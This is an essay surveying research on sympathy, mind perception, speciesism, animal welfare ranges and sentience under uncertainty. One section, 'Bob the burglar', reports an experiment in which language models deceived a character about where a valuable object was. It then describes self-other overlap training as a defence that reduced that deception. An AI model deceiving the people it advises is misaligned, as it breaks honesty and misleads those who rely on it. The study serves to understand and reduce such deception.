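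Sympathy can itself cause these failures. It makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and people can stop the unpleasantness by relieving the suffering or by ceasing to notice it, which is often easier. They can also persuade themselves that a beggar is a fraud, that he hardly counts, or that he likes living outdoors. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention. He suggests that people do so because they enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, because anxiety holds their attention, or because they love the person.

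Other people's reactions can discourage them too. The blogger Jai observed that people blame anyone who gets involved with a problem without solving it completely, even if they improved matters, while those who did nothing escape criticism. Byrnes suggests this happens because onlookers can judge someone's sympathy only by watching them with the sufferer. A woman who is abroad when her friend falls ill reveals nothing about how much she cares. If she visits, chats pleasantly and leaves, she may look cold, and she would make a better impression by sobbing that she wishes she could do more.

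Even strong sympathy may not lead people to respect what others want. Sympathy responds to how others seem to feel, so it gives some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to plug her into a machine that simulates a happy life even though she has refused. Byrnes thinks sympathy was part of the motive for lobotomies. He thinks most people never do such things mainly because they want approval, and the friend would be furious. On this account, people respect one another's wishes in large part because they care what others think of them.

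Sympathy also goes wrong in more ordinary ways. People give others what they themselves would want, help someone now in ways that cause trouble later, or neglect everyone else for the person in front of them. Anyone who cares about your feelings can also be manipulated by your tears.

### What the brain evidence supports

The circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes is confident that the brain has inborn detectors for other people and predictors that generalise from them. He is less sure of the proposed steps for reading another person's feelings, and he calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified its neurons. He guesses some are in the middle part of the hypothalamus, and suggests finding the brain's face detector and tracing where its connections lead.

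Rats choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat, and they free trapped rats they feel friendly towards. This behavior could come from a brain circuit with a setting for friendship, but Byrnes points out that it doesn't require one, since a happy rat might make a certain squeak that other rats find rewarding to hear.

Studies of people also suggest a link between caring and shared representations. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites work on people who have performed extreme acts of altruism. When these people see others in distress, their brain activity resembles their response to their own distress more closely than it does in most people. The resemblance is weaker than usual in people with psychopathic traits. Millidge and Byrnes both expect such a link, so these findings don't establish whether the overlap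 produces concern by itself or only as one part of an evolved circuit.

Everyday experience is also hard to interpret. A reader asked Byrnes how people can feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier, or admire a rival. He answered that a person can switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two, depending on what they are paying attention to. The reader wondered whether he was adding parts to the theory as he went, and proposed testing it by measuring people's facial muscles as they thought about a rival's good and bad qualities. Byrnes doubted that this would settle anything, and said that much of his reply was early brainstorming. The reader's worry is reasonable, because until someone can measure these switches, a theory that allows them to happen so quickly could fit almost any behaviour.

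### Bob the burglar

*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that large language models consistently beat humans, including psychology students, on tests of cognitive empathy, the ability to recognise feelings, but scored significantly lower than humans on affective empathy. Such tests can't establish whether a model feels anything. According to *From Encoding to Generation*, researchers don't yet know whether models' warm replies come from an internal representation of the user's emotions or just from the statistics of sympathetic language.

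Carauleanu and colleagues tried to give models something like the overlap seen in altruists. Their method, self-other overlap training, uses pairs of prompts. In one, the model itself plans to steal an object and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal it and the model must suggest a room to Bob. If *s* and *o* are the model's internal activations on the two prompts, at one chosen layer, training reduces the average squared difference between them:

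(1/*n*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

The researchers then tested whether the model would deceive a character named Bob. The model plays someone who wants to steal a valuable object and knows which of two rooms contains it. It has to recommend a room to Bob, who wants the object too. Recommending the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts.

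| Model | Deceptive answers at first | When asked to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The two larger models lost a little general ability, falling from about 8.8 to 8.4 and from 9.0 to 8.5 on a standard benchmark. In a treasure-hunt story that wasn't in their training, their rate of deception fell from about 100% to zero, while the smallest model still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time. All three models are weak by the standards of late 2026.

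A model trained this way might no longer be able to tell itself from Bob. To check this, Carauleanu and colleagues asked each model where Bob would think an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. Two models were still right every time, and the largest was right 95% of the time.

The model may be answering honestly for a simpler reason than concern for Bob. A thief advising himself would name the room with the valuable object. Training the model to process the Bob prompt in the same way pushes it towards the same answer, whether or not it has come to care about Bob's interests. Vaiana responded to criticism from Byrnes by saying that the experiments show only that the training reduces deception, not that it works better than other methods.

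*Artificial Empathy* (2026) says the method is based mainly on intuition and depends on correctly finding where a model represents itself and others. Carauleanu and colleagues themselves say their scenarios were simple and that they haven't yet tried the method on models that hide their intentions over long periods.

Byrnes's argument about tofu and feta suggests that if honesty towards Bob loses a model reward, later training might teach it to separate itself from Bob again. A second experiment partly tested this by rewarding a simulated agent for luring a colour-blind partner into a trap. Overlap training made the agent behave much like one that had never had a reason to deceive, even though luring the partner still earned reward. But the overlap training continued alongside that reward, like a brain mechanism that keeps protecting empathy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent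 would have stayed honest if overlap training had stopped.

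## Which minds do people care about, and how much?

People have nearly complete power over other animals and treat them very unequally. Some dogs sleep on their owners' beds, while pigs of similar intelligence spend their lives on factory farms. A mind that can feel sympathy may therefore feel it for some minds and not others. Psychologists have studied whom people care about by asking them to compare minds, choose whom to rescue and divide up money.

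### Feeling and planning

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked people online to compare thirteen characters, two at a time. The characters were a baby, a young girl, a man, a woman, a fetus, a man in a vegetative state, a dead woman, a dog, a chimpanzee, a frog, God, a robot called Kismet, and the respondent. In each survey, respondents judged the characters on one ability, such as which of the two was more capable of feeling pain. They completed 2,399 surveys, most about one of 18 mental abilities.

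The researchers then looked for abilities whose ratings rose and fell together, and found two main groups. They called one *experience*, the capacity to feel, and the other *agency*, the capacity to plan and act. The numbers below show how closely each ability's ratings followed experience and agency, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Ability | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0.97 | 0.15 |
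| Pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Planning | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Self-control | 0.18 | 0.97 |

Respondents found it more painful to imagine harming characters they credited with more experience, and they thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing someone's death. A baby has a lot of experience but little agency, so people want to protect it and don't blame it. A machine could have a lot of agency but little experience, and people could then blame it without wanting to protect it. The robot Kismet responded to people with facial expressions and babbling, but respondents credited it with very little experience.

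People largely agreed about these minds. Gray and colleagues compared groups such as men and women, or dog owners and everyone else. Of the 234 comparisons, 23 showed a statistically significant difference, when about 12 would be expected by chance alone.

Consciousness fits both dimensions almost equally well, which suggests that the division between them is not very clean. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that the division may reflect how people see the differences between characters, not how they think about mental life itself. Their four studies found three groups of abilities, which they called body (such as hunger), heart (such as pride) and mind (such as memory). On either account, people don't place minds on a single scale.

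### A human or a cleverer chimpanzee

People might put humans first because humans have more advanced minds, or simply because they are human. Philosophers call the second reason speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight just because of its species. The two reasons are hard to separate in ordinary life because nearly every human has abilities that other animals lack.

In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) used imaginary cases to separate the effects of species and mental capacity. They told 250 American adults about mentally impaired humans and chimpanzees, some with lower and some with higher mental capacity. Humans and chimpanzees at the same level had the same abilities, and all could suffer equally. Participants then had to choose who should get a medicine that could save only one life.

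| Choice | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler human, less able chimpanzee | 86% | 14% | 1% |
| Both abler | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| Both less able | 77% | 20% | 2% |
| Less able human, abler chimpanzee | 66% | 20% | 14% |

Mental capacity made some difference. When the human was less able, 77% of people saved the human over a less able chimpanzee, and 66% did so over a more able one. Most people saved the human even when the chimpanzee could use some language, make plans and feel grief, and the human could do none of these things.

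In a second experiment with 253 people, some of the chimpanzees were as clever as ordinary humans or cleverer. When the chimpanzee was cleverer than the human, 53% still saved the human and 29% saved the chimpanzee. Participants cared less about mental capacity when choosing between two humans than between two chimpanzees, so they seem to give it more weight when judging animals.

One reply is that people judge an individual by what is normal for its species, and a severely impaired human still belongs to an intelligent species. To test this, the researchers invented extraterrestrials called Atlans. Some participants read that Atlans were typically as intelligent as humans, and others that they were typically about as intelligent as monkeys. This made no significant difference. On average, 55% put humans ahead of Atlans when the species was described as intelligent as humans, and 60% did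 when it was described as about as intelligent as monkeys.

With monkeys in place of Atlans, the figure was 85%. In a later experiment, participants rated the minds of typical monkeys and typical Atlans about equally, at 40 and 43 on a scale where a human scored 100. Even so, 57% would harm a monkey to help a human, compared with only 35% who would harm an Atlan. The main difference was that participants considered monkeys animals. People therefore seem to be biased against animals in particular, as well as preferring humans.

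People also expect members of other species to be loyal to their own kind, though less strongly than they expect it of humans. When an Atlan had to choose between saving an Atlan and a human of equal intelligence, 40% thought it should save the Atlan, 46% thought it should flip a coin, and 14% thought it should save the human. When a human faced the same choice, 56% thought they should save the human.

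Participants were judging strange cases and may not have fully believed what they read. Some may have assumed that even an impaired human has a special quality that a chimpanzee lacks. The researchers excluded 41 people from the first experiment for rating the chimpanzees' minds lower than those of humans at the same level, but including them didn't change the pattern.

### Two sinking boats

Children are much less inclined than adults to put humans first. Wilks and Caviola (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, told 207 American children aged five to nine that two boats were sinking and they could save only one. One boat held humans and the other held dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to a hundred. The children could also say that they couldn't decide. A group of 222 adults answered the same questions.

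| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog: saved the human | 35% | 85% |
| One human or one dog: saved the dog | 28% | 8% |
| One human or one pig: saved the human | 57% | 93% |
| One human or one pig: saved the pig | 18% | 3% |

When one boat held a human and the other held a hundred dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs and 61% of the adults saved the human. The claim in the paper's summary that almost all adults chose the human is too strong, since 39% did not.

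The researchers combined each person's answers into a score. Each choice counted for log₂(2*x*) points, where *x* was the largest number of passengers on either boat, so a choice against one dog counted for 1 point, against ten for 4.3 and against a hundred for 7.6. Someone who always saved the humans scored about 15, and someone who valued the two species equally scored 0. For humans against dogs, adults averaged 9.9 and children 0.2. Children who regularly spent time with dogs averaged −2.3, and the other children averaged 2.4.

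The children don't seem to have simply picked the larger number. Some chose to save ten plates over one human, but the results were similar when those children were excluded, and children and adults also differed when each boat carried one passenger. The children also didn't think more highly of animals' minds than adults did, as both groups gave similar ratings when asked how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel.

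In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. Children again favoured humans less than adults did, so their answers seem to reflect what they think is right as well as which animals they like.

Paruzel-Czachura (2024) led a repeat of the study in Poland, using Lego figures and a runaway train. When the choice was between one human and one dog, 58% of children and 83% of adults saved the human. When it was between one human and one chimpanzee, 72% of children and 89% of adults did. Adults rated chimpanzees as more intelligent than dogs but were more willing to sacrifice them. In another task, 71% of the children and 61% of the adults gave a snack to a dog instead of a person or a chimpanzee. The snack result is weak evidence of moral priority, since people often feed dogs and participants may have thought the person could find a snack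 without help.

The Polish and American experiments couldn't establish whether children care less about species or less about intelligence. In *Becoming Speciesist* (2025), Caviola, Wilks and colleagues tested this in the United States and Spain with a story about magical snow that had made some humans and monkeys very clever and others much less so. They scored saving the human as −1, being unable to decide as 0, and saving the monkey as +1. When the human and the monkey were equally clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14. Spanish adults averaged −0.60 and Spanish children −0.18.

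Children in both countries gave less weight to species itself than adults did. When choosing between a human and a monkey smarter than any human, children tended to save the monkey (averages of 0.41 and 0.45), while adults leaned slightly towards the human. Children also valued intelligence, though American children valued it less than adults did.

Wilks and Caviola suggest that people learn the strong adult preference for humans. Young children in cities know animals mostly as pets and friendly cartoon characters, and learn only later how people use them. This is plausible, but the experiments don't follow anyone from childhood to adulthood, and preference for humans did not increase with age between five and nine. The results also don't show that the pattern is universal, because the United States, Poland and Spain are all Western countries, and children who grow up around hunting or slaughter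 might answer more like adults.

### Dogs, pigs and dinner

People give up nothing when they answer questions about whom to rescue. In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) made the choice slightly more real. They asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between two charities, then donated $100 in line with the answers. Both charities in each pair could spare one individual a day of pain for $10.

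Participants also rated how much each kind of individual could suffer. The middle column below shows how many points each kind would have received if participants had divided them in proportion to those ratings.

| Charities | First charity's share, by perceived suffering | First charity's actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 54 | 68 |
| Severely mentally disabled humans or chimpanzees | 49 | 72 |
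| Dogs or pigs | 51 | 69 |

Perceived capacity to suffer doesn't explain these divisions well. Participants thought chimpanzees were more intelligent than the disabled humans and at least as able to suffer, but gave the chimpanzees little more than a quarter of the points. They thought dogs were only slightly more sensitive than pigs, but gave dogs more than twice as many points.

The same researchers developed a questionnaire to measure speciesism, with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." In a sample of 1,108 Americans, the average answer was 3.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). People with higher scores gave less to animals, even after the researchers accounted for participants' beliefs about animals' minds. They also tended to score higher on measures of racism and sexism and lower on concern for others. These are correlations,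 so they don't establish that one attitude causes another.

The preference for dogs over other animals appears to have a different source than the preference for humans over animals. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) found that people favoured dogs more strongly, and humans less strongly, when asked to think emotionally than when asked to deliberate. The researchers suggest that people feel great affection for dogs but, on reflection, place humans above all animals and rank dogs, pigs, chimpanzees and elephants about equally.

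Most people don't want to hurt animals, yet they eat meat. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. People can live with it by believing that the animals they eat don't have much of a mind. Brock Bastian and colleagues tested this in 2012. In one experiment, they showed meat eaters a cow and a sheep, and said that one would go on grazing and the other would be slaughtered for meat. People credited the animal bound for slaughter with less of a mind, although nothing about the animal had changed.

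Caviola and colleagues cite a related finding from that work that people attributed less mind to food animals when they expected to eat meat soon. Other experiments they describe found the same tendency in people who had just eaten meat. This is good evidence that convenience affects how people judge minds. If people ate cows only because they had concluded that cows feel little, their view of cows would not depend on whether they were about to eat meat or had just eaten it.

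But people can eat pigs without denying that pigs have minds. In the donation experiment, the researchers presented the questions about minds as a biology quiz and asked for accurate answers. Participants rated pigs' capacity to suffer at 87 out of 100, close to the 91 they gave dogs. Custom may explain much of why people still eat pigs, since most people eat what those around them eat. *The Moral Standing of Animals* also found that rejecting speciesism and believing that people ought to be vegetarian were separate attitudes, with only a moderate correlation of 0.35.

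Children seem to learn gradually to think of some animals as food. TABLE, which publishes summaries of food research, describes a 2022 study in which children were less likely than adults to class farm animals as food and more likely to think people should treat them better.

### How far concern reaches

The philosopher Peter Singer described a "moral circle" that separates those who deserve moral consideration from those who don't. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) points out that early psychological research used the same all-or-nothing division. *Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) replaced it with a scale that allows for degrees. People sort 30 entities, from relatives and foreigners to murderers, chickens and trees, into four zones. An entity in the innermost zone scores 3 points and one outside the boundary scores 0, so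 totals run from 0 to 90.

Two people can get the same total in different ways. Someone who places ten entities in the innermost zone and the rest outside scores 30, as does someone who places all 30 in the outermost zone that still counts. The first person might give up a great deal for a few entities and ignore the rest, while the second has a little concern for all of them. The total combines the breadth and strength of a person's concern, and Crimston and colleagues report that it strongly predicts altruistic moral decisions.

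Concern also grows much more slowly than the number of individuals. In the American boat experiment, 85% of adults chose to save a human over one dog, and 61% still chose the human over a hundred dogs. Most adults therefore either valued a human more than a hundred times as much as a dog, gave each additional dog less weight, or did not add up the dogs' value at all.

The Spanish adults in the 2025 study were more responsive to numbers. When they chose between a clever human and an equally clever monkey, their average score was −0.60, favouring the human. With five such monkeys, it rose to 0.16, slightly favouring the monkeys. So numbers can change people's choices when they are small and people consider both groups together, but farming involves numbers too large for anyone to picture.

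People slaughter roughly 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten for every person alive, and most of them are chickens. Charities that work for farmed animals probably raise a few hundred million dollars a year worldwide, which is less than a cent per animal. In the donation experiment, people gave animals about a third of the money when the researchers presented the two charities side by side. The comparison is loose because governments and farmers also spend money on animal welfare, and the participants were giving away someone else's money. But the difference is large enough to suggest that what people say about animals doesn't reliably predict what they will give up for them.

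Public attitudes towards machines are also mixed. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, one in five US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to feel. Thirty-eight per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% supported a ban on creating it. Chatbots have become far more capable since then, so the figures may have changed. Supporting rights for sentient AI in a survey also doesn't require anyone to decide whether the chatbot they use at work is sentient, or to stop using it if it is.

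## Which minds should count, and how should they be weighed?

How people divide their concern among other beings doesn't settle how they should. Someone who loves dogs and eats pigs may be making a moral mistake, and philosophers disagree about what the mistake would be. They disagree about which beings are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count morally for their own sake. They also disagree about how much weight those interests should get and whether people owe such beings active help or only restraint.

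### What makes a being count?

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argues that a mind should count if it is sentient. He argues that kicking a stone along the road does it no harm because it can't suffer, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked, however little it understands, because it would suffer.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks much the same beings count, but for a different reason. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she begins with what it means for something to be good for someone. Sharpening is good for a knife only in the sense that it helps the knife do its job. Food similarly helps an animal keep going, but the animal also experiences things such as food and danger as good or bad, and acts on those feelings. It therefore has a good of its own, and Korsgaard concludes that people must treat it as an end in itself.

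Her argument adapts one from Kant. A man looking for lunch treats it as worth having, not just as something he wants. He does this as a creature for whom things can go well or badly, and a hen is such a creature too. Sebo (2019), in a review of the book, summarizes her conclusion as the claim that anyone who values anything must value every sentient being as an end.

The "must" is hard to justify. The man could say that his lunch matters to him and the hen's grain matters to the hen, but not believe that either matters absolutely, without obviously contradicting himself. In *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) also objects mainly to the steps Korsgaard takes from Kant, rather than to her extension of them to animals.

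Other philosophers think a being counts because it is an agent, with goals that it acts on. Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, defends a view of this kind, which van der Deijl rejects. The view implies that a machine with plans but no feelings could be a moral patient. A chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, yet few people think they wrong it by closing it mid-game. A defender of the agency view would need to explain what more a machine must have to count.

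Relationships could also matter. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) discusses the anthropologist Webb Keane's description of traditional hunters who treat their prey like people to whom they have obligations. But if only relationships mattered, a baby whom nobody loved would not count.

| Why a being counts | A newborn baby | A fish | A possible AI |
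|---|---|---|---|
| It can feel | Counts | Counts if it can feel pain | Counts only if it has feelings |
| It has a good of its own | Counts | Counts if things feel good or bad to it | Counts only if things feel good or bad to it |
| It acts on goals | Hardly counts yet | Counts to some extent | Could count without feelings |
| People have a relationship with it | Counts if somebody cares for it | Seldom counts, except as a pet | Counts if people befriend it |

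Babies are a problem for any view that requires sophisticated abilities for moral standing, since many adult animals can plan better than a newborn. Korsgaard, in *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, says that a human who can't reason is not a different kind of being from one who can. On her view, moral standing belongs to the subject of a whole life, so a baby has the same standing as the adult the baby will become.

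Whether fish feel anything is a factual question, and some scientists take seriously the possibility that they feel nothing, even when hooked. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) thinks there is strong evidence that fish are sentient, but he dislikes it when animal welfare scientists call the doubters "sentience deniers", because the uncertainty is real.

An AI's behaviour may reveal very little about whether it feels. Birch warns that a system or its designer may learn which behaviour people treat as a sign of feeling, and produce it for that reason. A chatbot trained on millions of descriptions of pain can describe pain whether or not it has ever felt any. Birch would look instead at how the system works inside, for example at whether it has a global workspace, a mechanism that makes information available to the whole system. Some scientists think this mechanism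 is what makes a brain conscious. If an AI had developed one without anyone designing it, Birch would treat its sentience as a realistic possibility.

### Is a pig's toothache as bad as yours?

On a common view, similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. Selter, in a review of *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, associates this view with Singer. If a pig and a person have equally painful toothaches, the toothaches matter equally on this view. Pigs don't get the vote, because they have no interest in voting. The same treatment can also harm some individuals more than others. Singer's example is a slap that would hurt a baby but that a horse would hardly notice.

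Kagan disagrees in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. He accepts that animals count, but gives them a lower moral status than people, and some animals a lower status than others. The pig's toothache would then matter less even though it hurts just as much. Kagan bases status on mental capacities, so he isn't favouring humans just for being human.

One of Kagan's reasons concerns fairness. Many people think society should give priority to whoever is worst off. A mouse's life is short and has much less in it than almost any human life, so if mice had the same status as people, fairness would seem to require spending enormous sums on mice. Kagan thinks this is absurd because mice have a lower status than people.

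Van der Deijl denies that equality is so demanding. There may also be other reasons not to spend the money; for example, nobody knows how to make a mouse's life much better. In a review, Sebo (2019) praises Kagan's book as a map of the subject but disagrees with its method and therefore with its conclusions. Some caution about method seems right, because people, who would rank above mice, have an interest in finding equality with mice absurd.

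Another problem for Kagan's view is that if status depends on mental capacities, some humans with severe cognitive disabilities would have a much lower status than other people, which most of us find unacceptable. He could base status on something else, such as the capacities they might have had, but it is unclear why that should matter so much.

Another objection is that Kagan counts the capacity for welfare twice. Delon accepts that people may owe more to animals with a greater capacity for welfare, but thinks this capacity can't also determine how much each bit of welfare counts. Suppose a hen's worst pain is a third as intense as a human's. If her status is also a third of a human's for the same reason, her worst pain counts for only a ninth as much. The objection applies only to the extent that status depends on the capacity for welfare, so Kagan could avoid it by basing status on something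 separate, such as the ability to plan.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously self-serving" to suppose that humans are just above the threshold for taking priority over every animal, and that there is no higher threshold. If more sophisticated minds deserve more weight, AIs might one day deserve more than people do.

Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, calls it an "absurd idea" that some animals are more important than others. She suggests that some things may be worse for animals with more unified selves. Someone could therefore save a person rather than a mouse because the person has more to lose, without considering the person more important.

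### How many hens for a year of human life?

Equal consideration doesn't establish how much a hen can suffer. *Welfare Range Estimates*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, attempts to quantify this for eleven farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst an individual can feel at a given moment. If humans' welfare ranged from −50 to 50 and chickens' from −5 to 5, a chicken's range would be 10% of a human's.

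Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so Rethink Priorities used indirect evidence:

1. The researchers assumed that welfare consists entirely of good and bad feelings, and that feelings evolved to help animals learn, compare options and notice what matters.
2. They listed over 90 traits that might indicate how intense such feelings can be, such as caring for young, having a concept of oneself, and dropping a habit that no longer earns a reward.
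3. They searched published research for each trait in each species. As Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* explains, they rated the species as likely or unlikely to have the trait, and put "unknown", or 50%, where they found no evidence.
4. They combined the ratings using several models and adjusted the results for how fast each animal may experience time and how likely it is to be sentient at all.

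The results are fractions of the human range. The low and high columns are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Species | Middle | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 | 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 | 0.073 |

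To compare helping hens with helping a person, suppose, as Rethink Priorities does for illustration, that a caged hen spends the year half as badly off as she could be, and a hen in a cage-free barn a quarter as badly off as she could be. Moving a hen to the barn then gains her a quarter of the negative part of her welfare range. If the worst feelings are as intense as the best, for both hens and humans, the yearly gain per hen, in years of healthy human life, is a quarter of her welfare range.

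- **Low estimate:** 0.25 × 0.002 = 0.0005, so 2,000 hens equal one healthy human year
- **Middle estimate:** 0.25 × 0.332 = 0.083, so 12 hens do
- **High estimate:** 0.25 × 0.869 ≈ 0.217, so about 5 hens do

Giving one person fifty more healthy years would therefore do as much good as giving about 600 hens a year in the barn, on the middle estimate. The number of hens is 100,000 on the low estimate and 230 on the high one. It also depends on how the hen's range of feeling is split between good and bad. If her worst feelings were nine times as intense as her best, with the total range unchanged, a year in the barn for about 7 hens would do as much good as one healthy human year on the middle estimate, instead of 12.

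The figures compare feelings at a given moment, and people live much longer than hens, so the figures don't imply that three hens are worth one person. An animal with half the human range of feeling and a ten-year life has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a human who lives to eighty.

### What could be wrong with the estimates

Rethink Priorities found it implausible that bees have a wider welfare range than salmon, but did not adjust the result because its researchers had no principled way to correct it. They suspect that fish score low mainly because scientists have studied them less. In the 2024 book that grew out of the project, the average estimate for carp is 0.24, compared with an earlier median of 0.089. The book's averages for pigs and chickens are 0.44 and 0.40.

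The ratings also leave out differences of degree. Hens and humans both care for their young, so both are rated as having the trait, even though humans do it for about eighteen years. The researchers accept this limitation, but fear that any scale they invented would favour humans. They also accept that studies of animals report few negative results. They would reduce their estimates by perhaps 25% to 50% to account for this, but not by 90%.

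*Welfare comparisons within and across species* raises a more basic problem. If one animal shows weaker signs of distress than another, it may be suffering less, or it may be suffering just as much and showing it differently. More research on the same traits wouldn't necessarily settle which is true, because someone would still have to decide how those traits relate to feelings.

A weighting based on neuron counts might put a shrimp at about a millionth of a human, some 30,000 times below the middle estimate. Rethink Priorities doubts that neuron counts are a good guide, but gave them some weight. Without them, the very low figure for pigs would be 0.20 instead of 0.005.

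Philosophers also dispute the assumption that only feelings matter. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, report the objection that the assumption partly favours humans, since mental states may matter more to humans than to other species. Rethink Priorities thinks dropping the assumption would reduce the animal figures by about two thirds at most, and a reduction of that size would make 36 hens equal to a healthy human year. Višak, in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, argues that all beings with welfare have the same capacity for it, which would bring the number of hens down to four.

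The project's broad conclusion is more reliable than its precise numerical estimates. Fischer, who led the project, says in *New Open Access Book* that many farmed animals can probably have pains "that aren't that much less intense" than human ones. Rejecting this would require a reason to think that human intelligence makes pain itself much more intense, and it isn't obvious that it does. Intelligence lets people worry about what a pain means, but it also lets them remind themselves that the pain will stop, which a dog can't do.

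### When nobody knows who can feel

At 26, Kate Bainbridge developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and became unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening it had been and said she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

Birch opens his book with her story because it shows how much harm people can do by assuming that someone feels nothing. But we can't simply assume that everything feels something. A technical note by Rethink Priorities, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, gives an average chance of sentience of 93% for pigs, 88% for chickens and 47% for bees. The plausible values for bees range from about 4% to 91%.

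Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, proposes asking whether an animal is a "sentience candidate" rather than whether it is sentient. An animal qualifies if there is evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if people know enough to design precautions. He includes all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs, lobsters and adult insects. He classes spiders, snails and insect larvae as "investigation priorities", which scientists should study further.

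When researchers give hermit crabs electric shocks, the crabs seem to weigh the strength of the shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon. Birch thinks that representing risks and opportunities in this way makes sentience more likely. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that a being can do this without consciousness, as a chess program does.

Sebo (2024), in *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, compares Birch's book with his own, *The Moral Circle* (2025). Sebo would give some moral consideration to any being with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering. People already accept similar reasoning about drunk driving, which is wrong even if a particular trip has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone. This consideration needn't be equal, and Sebo leaves open whether a being's interests should count for less when the being is less likely to matter.

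| | Sebo | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| What must be possible | The being matters, perhaps because it has goals or is alive | The being can feel |
| How likely it must be | At least one in a thousand | A realistic possibility, with no figure |
| Plants, microbes and the AI of 2024 | Might count | Too speculative |
| What people owe | Reducing harm, and probably some help | Not causing needless suffering |
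| Farming | End industrial animal farming eventually | Mostly reform it, but ban octopus farming |

Birch would let citizens' panels decide which precautions are proportionate to the risk. He looks for rules that people with any reasonable view can accept, and Sebo reports a worry that this gives defenders of the status quo a veto. But according to LSE's *Ethics and animal sentience*, a report Birch led in 2021 resulted in the UK extending its animal welfare bill to octopuses, crabs and lobsters.

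Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that both men avoid the radical conclusions of their own principles. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of being sentient, and that a sentient insect has a millionth of a human's capacity to feel. Their expected total, measured in humans, is

10¹⁹ × 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹²,

or a trillion, more than a hundred times the human population. If people added up welfare in this way, insects would take priority over humanity. A fairly balanced panel would have about a hundred insect representatives for every human one, and Birch doesn't propose anything of the sort.

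Sebo accepts that humans may not always take priority, and he closes his book by asking how powerful digital minds should treat biological minds if they were unsure whether biological minds mattered. He gives practical reasons for putting people first to some extent for now: people understand one another's needs better, they have special ties to one another, and they can't help anyone for long if they neglect themselves. But these reasons may not outweigh a hundredfold difference. Readers who find the conclusion absurd may reject one of the premises, such as the claim that tiny amounts of welfare in separate minds add up to a large amount.

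Caution doesn't settle the matter either, because people disagree about which mistake would be worse. Someone most concerned about hurting fish would restrict fishing on weak evidence that fish feel pain, while someone most concerned about people's liberty and livelihoods would demand strong evidence first.

### Hay over the fence

In the winter of 2017–18, the Oostvaardersplassen, a fenced nature reserve in the Netherlands, had far more deer, horses and cattle than its grass could feed. The managers largely did not intervene, though rangers shot animals too weak to survive until spring. Thousands of animals died, and protesters threw hay over the fence.

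Everyone involved could say they were acting for the animals' sake. The deer wanted hay, but feeding them would have let more survive to breed, and more might then have starved in a later winter. Contraceptive darts could have kept the herd small enough for the grass to feed, which might have been better for the animals' welfare, though no deer wants to be infertile. Leaving the herd alone let the deer live in their own way but also let them starve.

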